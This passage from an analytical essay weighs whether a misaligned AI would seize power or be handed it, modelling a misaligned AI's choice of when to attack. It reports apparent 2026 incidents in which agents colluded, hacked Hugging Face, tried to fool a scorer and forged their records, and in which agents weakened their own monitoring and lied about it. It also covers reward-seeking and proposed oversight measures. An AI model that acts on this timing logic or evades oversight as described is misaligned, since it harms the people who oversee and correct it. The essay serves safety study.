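Greenblatt has also described a version in which the AIs may never attack. In *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, a 2025 interview by Rob Wiblin, he calls it the "humans give the AIs everything they need" story and says it may be the most plausible. The AIs sabotage safety research and fake its results, but otherwise they cure diseases, build up industry and wait. They act against people only if people get in the way, which might not happen. In principle, they could settle space for their own purposes while everyone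 on Earth lives comfortably and believes that alignment succeeded. These AIs would still have seized power, because they got and kept it by deception, but without having to fight for it.

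## How the speed of AI progress changes the answer

People need time to give AI systems everything a takeover requires. In a fast takeoff, most governments and companies would still be running trials when an AI first became able to take over.

A misaligned AI seems more likely to seize power in a fast takeoff, and more likely to be given it in a slow one. But the speed of progress also affects how long the AI can safely wait, and slow progress can push it to attack before people have given it much power.

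### Three rates

The speed of AI progress affects whether a misaligned AI would seize power or wait for people to hand it over. The relevant rates are how fast the AI's own abilities grow, how fast institutions can hand over authority, and how often developers replace their models. These rates may not change together. A company's AI might become a far better hacker in a few weeks, while the board that could give it more authority meets four times a year. Its developer might release a new model every few months, whether or not the board is ready for one.

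A misaligned AI has reason to wait before trying to seize power if its abilities and authority are growing, but it has reason to hurry if developers replace their models often. If waiting would double its chance of success, it does better to wait if the chance of being replaced first is below 50%.

### A fast case and a slow case

The AI from the earlier timing example would have a 20% chance of success if it attacked today, and it values control at 1 and failure at 0. The figures here are again invented.

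In the fast case, the AI's chance of success reaches 90% in six months, but it has a 20% risk of being replaced before then. Waiting therefore gives it a 72% chance overall (0.9 × 0.8), so it waits. After those six months, it has little reason to wait longer. Even if another six months would make success certain, the same replacement risk would lower its overall chance to 80%, compared with 90% if it attacked at once.

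Society would not have handed over much in six months. In the timing example, delegation outside the AI's developer added 15 percentage points a year to the AI's chance of success. At that rate, it would account for only 7.5 points of the 70-point rise. The AI would also refuse any secure grant worth less than 0.72, and no government is likely to negotiate one that large in six months.

In the slow case, the AI's chance of success rises by only 5 percentage points a year, and it has a 50% chance of being replaced each year. Waiting a year is worth 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, which is less than the 0.20 from attacking today. The AI therefore attacks now, with an 80% chance of failure, unless people offer it a secure grant worth more than 0.20.

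| Case | Chance of success after waiting | Chance the AI is still there | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 20% risk over six months | 90% after six months | 80% | 0.72 |
| Fast, 50% risk a year | 90% after six months | 71% | 0.64 |
| Slow, 50% risk a year | 25% after one year | 50% | 0.125 |
| Slow, 10% risk a year | 45% after five years | 59% | 0.27 |

Replacement risk hardly affects the AI's choice in the fast case, where attacking today is the better plan only if the risk over the six months exceeds 78%. In the slow case, the risk determines the choice. Waiting is the better plan if the yearly risk is below 20%, and attacking is better if it is higher.

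*AI 2027* describes fast progress, yet its AIs wait more than two years after they could perhaps have carried out a coup. They can wait because hardly anyone could replace them. Suppose an AI with a 90% chance of success could raise it to 99% by waiting another six months, with only a 5% risk of being replaced in that time. Waiting would give it about a 94% chance overall, so it would keep accepting whatever people gave it.

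### New models and old goals

Even when progress is fast, a misaligned AI that decides to wait may not be the one able to take over six months later, because developers make AI stronger mainly by training new models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists six Claude models that Anthropic released in 2025. At that pace, a model is almost certain to have a successor within a year.

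As in a misalignment cycle, the AI's best choice depends on whether its goals carry over to the next model. If the developer trains three new models in six months, and each has an 80% chance of keeping the old goals, the goals survive about half the time. Waiting is then worth 0.46, which is still more than attacking today is worth. But if each new model has less than about a 61% chance of keeping the goals, the AI does better by attacking immediately, however fast its successors will improve.

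Fast progress does not always make a misaligned AI patient, because it can also mean more new models in the same period, and so more chances for the AI's goals to disappear.

### A grant inside one company

In the fast case, the developer may already have given the AI what it needs most before it attacks: computing power, permission to run experiments and the job of building the next model. The developer can do this without a vote in any legislature. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026.

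The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is that AIs will do the AI research. If people didn't give an AI that role, its abilities might not grow so fast. Even a very quick seizure could therefore depend on people having given an AI power, though only a few hundred people at one company would have had any say in it.

The same few people might later give AIs much more power. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July proposal that troubled Teslo, warns that even if developers align their AIs, a tiny group could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would offer this group various ways to proceed, some of which would amount to taking over the world. If the AIs only seemed aligned, one executive could quickly give them more power than most governments would grant over many years.

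A superintelligence that could build its own infrastructure might need only one company to give it power, but an AI like Sable would have to wait for other institutions to do the same or deceive them.

### Power that no single AI holds

If progress is slow, AI systems could come to make most important decisions without any one model holding much power for long. Suppose four developers each release a new model every year, each model has its own unrelated goals, and AI systems take over another 5% of society's important decisions each year. After 16 years, AI systems make 80% of all important decisions, but each developer's current model makes only 20% and will lose its share to the next model within a year.

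People have lost control to AIs without any AI seizing power, and no single AI has gained control. A misaligned model from the sixth year got almost nothing out of this takeover. AIs as a class may not need to seize power, even though each misaligned AI would have to in order to achieve its own goals.

That changes if the models share goals or agree to act together. The four current models could form an alliance in the sixteenth year, when together they control most of what matters, though they would still have to divide it among themselves.

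### The debate about takeoff speed

Bostrom and Yudkowsky originally pictured one project whose AI improves itself so quickly that the project leaves everyone else far behind. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slow takeoff was more likely, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone built an incredibly intelligent one. That earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the more intelligent AI would.

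In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano suggested calling a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year and the world economy now grows at about 3%. He was also less certain of a slow takeoff than his reputation suggests, putting the chance of a fast one at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

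If Christiano was right, many institutions will already depend heavily on AI for important work by the time any AI is able to take over, and several developers will have AIs of similar ability. That makes it easier to imagine a gradual loss of control and harder to imagine a lone AI conquering an unprepared world.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replied that one project could still pull far enough ahead under slow takeoff. He argued that for most of history a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to conquer the world, but that after the Industrial Revolution it probably was. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster again, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common between companies.

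He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had overlooked that faster progress shortens the lead a company has by about as much as it shortens the lead the company needs. For example, if a company has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the company is three years ahead. If the rival begins to gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the company less than four months ahead.

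As AI progress speeds up, a leading company can keep its lead in years only if its own progress speeds up too, which depends on how much it discovers for itself. Kokotajlo compared this to two cars accelerating onto a highway. If each relies on its own engine, the car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. Ideas that everyone can use are like a strong wind pushing both cars, which shrinks the gap in seconds. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

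He imagined such a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than war, usually after its own AIs had taken over the company. This again combines the routes, since the AIs would seize the company and the government might then give them much of the rest of their power.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether an AI developer can keep a large lead. When METR studied Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic removed information from the published report that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information can preserve a lead. But *AI 2040* predicts that whoever wins the race will not be far ahead, and says China could probably steal the recipe for a very advanced model if an American company trained one soon.

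### Forecasts in late 2026

Before the latest evidence, many forecasts fell between the extremes. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The post compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope can be continuous and still much too steep.

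The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts several times. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update changed little.

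The group's forecasts then changed sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

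The group changed its forecast mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup this large below 4%. The surprise is a good reason to revise the forecast and a reason to expect further revisions.

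Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes about ten times as much research labor. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments is limited, finding them two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

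If this process reinforces itself, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which would be close to the fast case. The evidence that it will reinforce itself is weaker than the evidence that automation is coming soon. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now expects AI to automate AI research considerably earlier than he did before, but that he is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

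METR's report is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The group's other methods put the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they are not fully independent of one another, because several use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate of its speedup.

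### What the measurements leave open

METR also publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI abilities are growing. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

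That rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, means roughly a tenfold increase every year. It is much faster than the doubling every seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025, but not obviously faster than recent progress. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with about 110 days at this rate. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

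If the current trend continued for six months, the longest horizons would go from 27 hours to about 86, or roughly two working weeks. That alone seems unlikely to raise an AI's chance of taking over the world from 20% to 90%. The fast case probably requires either progress that accelerates well beyond the current trend or a threshold at which a modest gain in ability makes a very large difference.

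The trend looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current rate.

However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AIs could go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. The best models had passed the easier range, below 30 minutes, by early 2025, so this casts more doubt on the older part of the trend than on the recent part.

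A larger concern is that the tasks leave out work that a computer can't easily check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautioned that the speedup might not extend to other work.

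A misaligned AI that was excellent at finding security holes but poor at judging people might attack too soon. Rapid progress on checkable tasks could therefore lead to more failed attempts before a successful one.

Performance inside AI companies also looks less impressive than the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real research with the length extrapolated from METR's data for the same models. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running trained models.

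A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate. If real-world horizons were growing as fast as benchmark horizons, Naam's comparison would imply only that a fast takeoff comes later. He argues that they are growing much more slowly, but his evidence is OpenAI's figures from June to October, a short record from one company. He acknowledges the objections that some tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be further ahead.

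The evidence covers one of the three rates fairly well, and only for certain kinds of work. None of these studies measures how quickly a ministry or a bank would hand over authority, or how often a new model shares the goals of the old one. Nobody has a way to convert a time horizon into a chance of an AI taking over the world.

### The likelier route at each speed

AI companies have so far delegated to AI much faster than governments have, since government leaders have strong reasons to keep final authority over decisions. If that continues and AI advances as quickly as the AI Futures Project forecast for 2027, an early seizure is more likely than a society-wide handover. If progress is slower, as Naam expects, institutions have more time to delegate, and the result depends more on whether misaligned goals persist from one model to the next.

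| Speed | Circumstances | Likelier route | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | The AI's goals usually carry over to new models | A short wait, then a seizure while people still run most institutions | An AI can take over using what one company has given it |
| Fast | The AI controls the training of its successors | People hand over most of their power, and the AI seizes the rest if it still needs to | Governments and companies adopt AI very quickly, and the AI can hide its goals |
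| Fast | The AI's goals seldom carry over | An immediate attempt that probably fails | The AI expects to be replaced and has little to lose |
| Slow | The AI's goals seldom carry over, and nobody offers a secure grant | Early attempts by some AIs, while power gradually passes to AI systems as a class | Failed attempts do not persuade people to stop delegating |
| Slow | People offer a secure grant | The AI accepts lawful power | The grant is worth more to the AI than its best plan of attack, and it trusts the promise |
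| Slow | The AI's goals usually carry over | The AI accepts years of delegation, followed by a late seizure or none | People keep delegating, and the AI's chance of success keeps rising |

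## What each view says to watch for

Which route is more likely depends on things nobody can check directly, such as whether an AI's goals carry over to its successors. But an AI preparing to seize power should leave different signs from a society that is giving power away. Suppose the company's owners hire an investigator to find out whether they are losing control. She should check what the AI has opened, copied or concealed if they fear a seizure, and what the board still decides if they fear that they are giving the company away.

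### If the AI would seize power

An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success. The seizure view therefore predicts attempts, mostly failed, by AIs too weak to win. These AIs would use access without permission and hide what they had done. They would also resist correction, for example by copying themselves before a shutdown or deliberately doing poor work on research that might expose them.

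Anthropic's alignment researchers have used case studies to turn such threats into specific actions that developers can measure, including altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. An investigator can look for these actions without knowing the AI's ultimate goals.

A stronger AI can wait, as in a treacherous turn, and then the warning signs may stop. This makes the seizure view hard to test, because an AI that is waiting would look much like a harmless one. If the view is right, though, misconduct should appear first in weaker models and then fade in stronger ones, even if nobody has done anything that would explain the improvement.

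### If people would give it power

On the delegation view, the AI may behave well throughout, so the investigator would learn little by watching it. She could instead ask the board which of the AI's proposals it had turned down in the past year, and ask the staff to explain, without consulting the AI, why the last data center was built where it was. She could also propose running the business for a month with the AI switched off. If the managers refused because they would lose their customers, that would show the business already depended on the AI.

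One could ask the same questions about a whole society by tracking how much of national income still goes to human workers, how much government revenue comes from AI companies, and whether any institution could order every firm to switch off a system at the same time.

These signs indicate how much a misaligned AI could gain without breaking a rule. They don't show whether the AI is misaligned, because a society run by perfectly loyal AIs would have all of them too.

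### If the routes combine

In a scenario like *AI 2027*, people give an AI most of its power and the AI seizes the rest, so both sets of signs matter. But people grant power because the AI behaves well, and good behavior becomes weaker evidence of alignment as the AI becomes more capable.

Suppose the owners think there is a 50% chance that their AI is misaligned. If a weak misaligned AI had an 80% chance of revealing its misalignment within a year, a year of good conduct should lower their estimate to about 17%. If a strong one had only a 2% chance, the same year of good conduct should lower it to about 49%. But the board may well treat the two years alike, even though it is about to put the strong AI in charge of security.

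### Whether covert tendencies would show early

Yudkowsky and Soares think a capable AI would hide its intentions until it could win. In an online discussion of their book, an alignment researcher argued that people would see the danger growing well before then.

The researcher pictured a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and doing more important work. For people to see nothing, an early model would have to start acting covertly, care only about taking over the world, identify with models that did not yet exist, and wait several generations for one of them to act. It would also have to hide perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else it did. The researcher found this very unlikely. If a tendency to act covertly grows, it should grow gradually and cause larger and larger failures in the real world. People might explain those failures away, but they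 would then have missed many chances to notice the problem.

Another participant replied with a case in which early failures would not help much. Suppose AIs above some level of ability reliably hide their scheming, but cannot take over until they reach a much higher level. Developers could then study scheming only in AIs below the first level, but their methods would have to work up to the second. AIs just below the first level would be especially hard to learn from, because after a fix nobody could tell whether such an AI had stopped scheming or had become slightly better at concealing it.

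Both arguments can be right about the same series of models. In this invented example, each model is twice as likely to act covertly as the one before it, and developers are less likely to notice.

| Model | How often it acts covertly when tempted | Chance that developers notice | Rate that developers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
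| 5 | 16% | 2% | 0.3% |

Developers get a warning from the first three models. If they don't act on it, the next two look like progress, and the fifth looks the safest. A critic in the same discussion expects commercial pressure alone to produce a similar pattern. A company would apply a fix that reduces the misconduct without eliminating it, find the model usable again, and then train a stronger one whose remaining misalignment is harder to see.

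### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about how current AIs misbehave comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and described what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

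OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

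The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had obtained it in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer and hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and it found that 97 were interested in the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer never actually checked how the agents had obtained the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

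Many agents recognized that they were exceeding their task. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. But a search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

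The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and about 7% of them faked parts of the record of their own actions. The forgeries Wijk and colleagues found were small tests meant to fool the scorer. The agents rarely showed any interest in deceiving people, and when they did, it was weak.

That last finding is less certain than the others. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. More careful forgeries would also have been harder to find. Even an inquiry into AI misconduct had to rely on AI for review that people could not have done in the time available, and under the delegation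 view, such reliance is one of the signs to watch for.

### What the attack suggests about motives

The attack involved unauthorized access and concealment, two of the signs that the seizure view predicts. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering credentials, access and information that might be useful to the group. This fits the old argument that power helps with almost any goal, since the agents' original goal was only to pass a test.

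The attack does not look like patient strategy, because the agents took large risks for a small gain at a company that was already giving agents a lot of its research work. It would have been a disaster for an AI with long-term plans, because OpenAI responded by locking away the weights of the model mainly responsible, keeping its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, and requiring closer monitoring of capable models in training and testing.

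But these agents had little future to lose, because each would stop running when its fixed budget ran out. An agent that cares only about this week's score has no reason to wait for more authority next year, so we would expect this kind of attack from AIs with short horizons.

The agents' cooperation is more troubling for anyone who hopes AIs will obstruct one another. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents leaving the work to others. But about 95% of the agents were copies of one model, and OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings. The agents also ignored one another's requests and got in each other's way. The attack is therefore good evidence that copies of a model may act as a loose team, but poor evidence about whether rival companies'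 AIs would form an alliance.

### How long people took to notice

The attack also bears on the argument that covert tendencies would grow gradually. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks and communicated with each other without authorization more often as training went on. That is the kind of gradual warning the alignment researcher predicted.

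People saw some of the agents' activity at the time. In late May, a team at OpenAI observed an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden access to the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

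OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had improved that system with hindsight, and no such monitor was running on these tests in July. The gradual signal existed, but for at least seven weeks it did not lead anyone to stop the agents.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the simpler cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, in which copies of themselves keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. The agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could come to control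 it, and by then governments and armies might depend on its systems too.

This path combines the two routes, because the agents would seize a hidden foothold and people would unknowingly give them most of the rest. The 50% is Cotra's impression of how severe the attack was, not a measurement. The remaining steps include those with the least evidence from July, such as staying hidden for months and winning over later models. She points out that the July agents were hardly trying to hide from people, and she isn't sure there will be another warning as clear as this one.

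### The cases of October

Two disclosures in October describe similar but smaller incidents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

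OpenAI's cases came closer to resistance to oversight. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, by ABC News, describes two incidents in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

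If over-persistence is the right explanation, the agent weakened the monitoring because it was in the way of a task. An AI that wanted to escape oversight would also have had a reason to weaken it, and the false denial fits that explanation slightly better. But a single lie is weak evidence, because models also give false accounts of ordinary work. It would be more informative to know whether agents weaken monitoring when that doesn't help with the task.

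Anthropic had made a similar distinction in a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals, though it had seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish a task. All the 2026 incidents described here could be of this milder kind. But an AI that will break rules to finish a task also has weak inhibitions, and in Carlsmith's framework, weak inhibitions make a takeover more attractive to any AI with larger goals.

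### What training rewards

A model's desire to score well could lead to larger goals. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this desire in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often did what the grader wanted.

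This tendency grows gradually, as the alignment researcher would expect, and the experimenters could see it because they had made the grader's preferences conflict with everyone else's. In ordinary use, what the grader rewards is mostly what users want, so a model that serves the grader looks helpful. Cotra's fictional Alex started out this way, before it realized it could control the grader. The o3 experiment supports only the beginning of her story, since preferring to please a grader is very different from planning to overpower one.

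### Why the risk may be low for now

In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, based partly on examples that the public version leaves out.

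In Carlsmith's terms, this kind of safety comes from the AI's low chance of success. The AI might still want more than it has and be willing to lie and steal to get it. The safety is real, but it lasts only until the AI becomes more capable, and METR's measurements show capabilities rising quickly. On this reading, if 2026 passed without incident, that would tell us little about what an AI would do once it could succeed in taking power.

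### Measuring how much people have handed over

Incidents are evidence about AIs. For evidence about what people have given up, Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report to governments a set of measures that cover review and decisions.

| What to find out | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone would catch a serious problem | The share of deliberately planted flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss |
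| How quickly people respond | The time from an agent's action to an alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to a fix |
| How independently agents do research | The level of automation for each kind of task, with a warning where AI leads every task in a line of research |
| What agents can do without asking | The computing power they can spend on experiments at their own discretion, and their access to training runs and evaluations |
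| Which decisions stay with people | A list of decisions that the company reserves for people, such as large training runs, deployments and shutdowns |
| Whether people really make those decisions | The share of deliberately flawed proposals that they reject |
| Whether the limits hold | A description of every case in which an AI made a reserved decision anyway |

Other industries already run tests with planted flaws. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto its screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the examiners already know. If an AI company's monitors flagged 90% of the planted flaws and its reviewers recognized 80% of those, the company would miss 28% of all the planted flaws, however good each layer looked by itself. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how many flaws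 the company would catch, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

Response times matter because agents keep working while people decide what to do. In one case OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours.

The measure of research independence corrects for a weakness in company-wide averages, which don't show how AI-led work is spread across projects. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. That average would be the same whether Claude led a quarter of the tasks in every project, with people closely involved everywhere, or every task in a quarter of the projects. In the second case, some of those projects could already be improving AI with people doing little more than approving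 the results.

All of this depends on honest reporting, so Pistillo and colleagues also want outsiders to check the reports. They note that when METR assessed Anthropic's research, a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped from the scope partway through.

These measures apply to a few companies, and nobody has proposed an equally detailed set for banks, ministries or armies. They also measure an AI's opportunities, not its intent. A company with an excellent AI could report the same figures as one with a misaligned AI that is waiting to act. The second company's figures might even look better if its AI had learned to recognize planted flaws.

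### Observations that would separate the views

Once improper access is no longer useful for its task, an AI that was only cheating should lose interest in it, while one that wanted power for larger purposes should try to keep it. The July attack can't show which the agents would have done, because a large share of them stopped running at the same moment on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Similarly, if agents began to slip material into the training of new models when no task called for it, this would be much stronger evidence of long-term aims than even a large number of hacked websites.

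Companies could also run an experiment in which they give some copies of a model wide permissions and a way to report an impossible task without penalty, and give other copies neither. OpenAI is already training its models to recognize broken tasks and stop. If the copies with better legitimate options stopped breaking rules, that would favor Barnett's view that AIs will usually prefer lawful means when they have them. If wider permissions led mainly to bigger violations, that would mean delegation was making a seizure of power easier more quickly than it was removing the need for one.

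Developers would need a second source of evidence to interpret a fall in visible misconduct. They could read a model's internal activity, or observe its behavior when it has no reason to suspect a test. If misconduct fell on every measure, the models would probably be getting safer. If it fell only where the models knew people were looking, they would probably be getting better at hiding it, as the seizure view predicts.

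The delegation view predicts that warnings won't stop people for long. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, which it called a "warning shot". Yet between August and November, the amount of work its agents did per day of human labor nearly doubled. This gives the view some support, although a company can delegate more work and supervise it better at the same time. The support would be stronger if companies dropped the new restrictions once they became expensive, or if a second attack of the same size led to a smaller response.

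The clearest test would be to try to take back control of something important. A government could order a bank, a port or an AI company to run without its main AI system for a week, and see what went wrong. If the attempt failed because customers left and managers begged for the system's return, it would show how much power people had given away. If the system had copied itself elsewhere or locked out its administrators, people would learn that it was prepared to seize power. A strong and patient AI might give up control and wait for the week to end. Even then, people would learn that they could still manage without it. The test is possible only before the point of no return.
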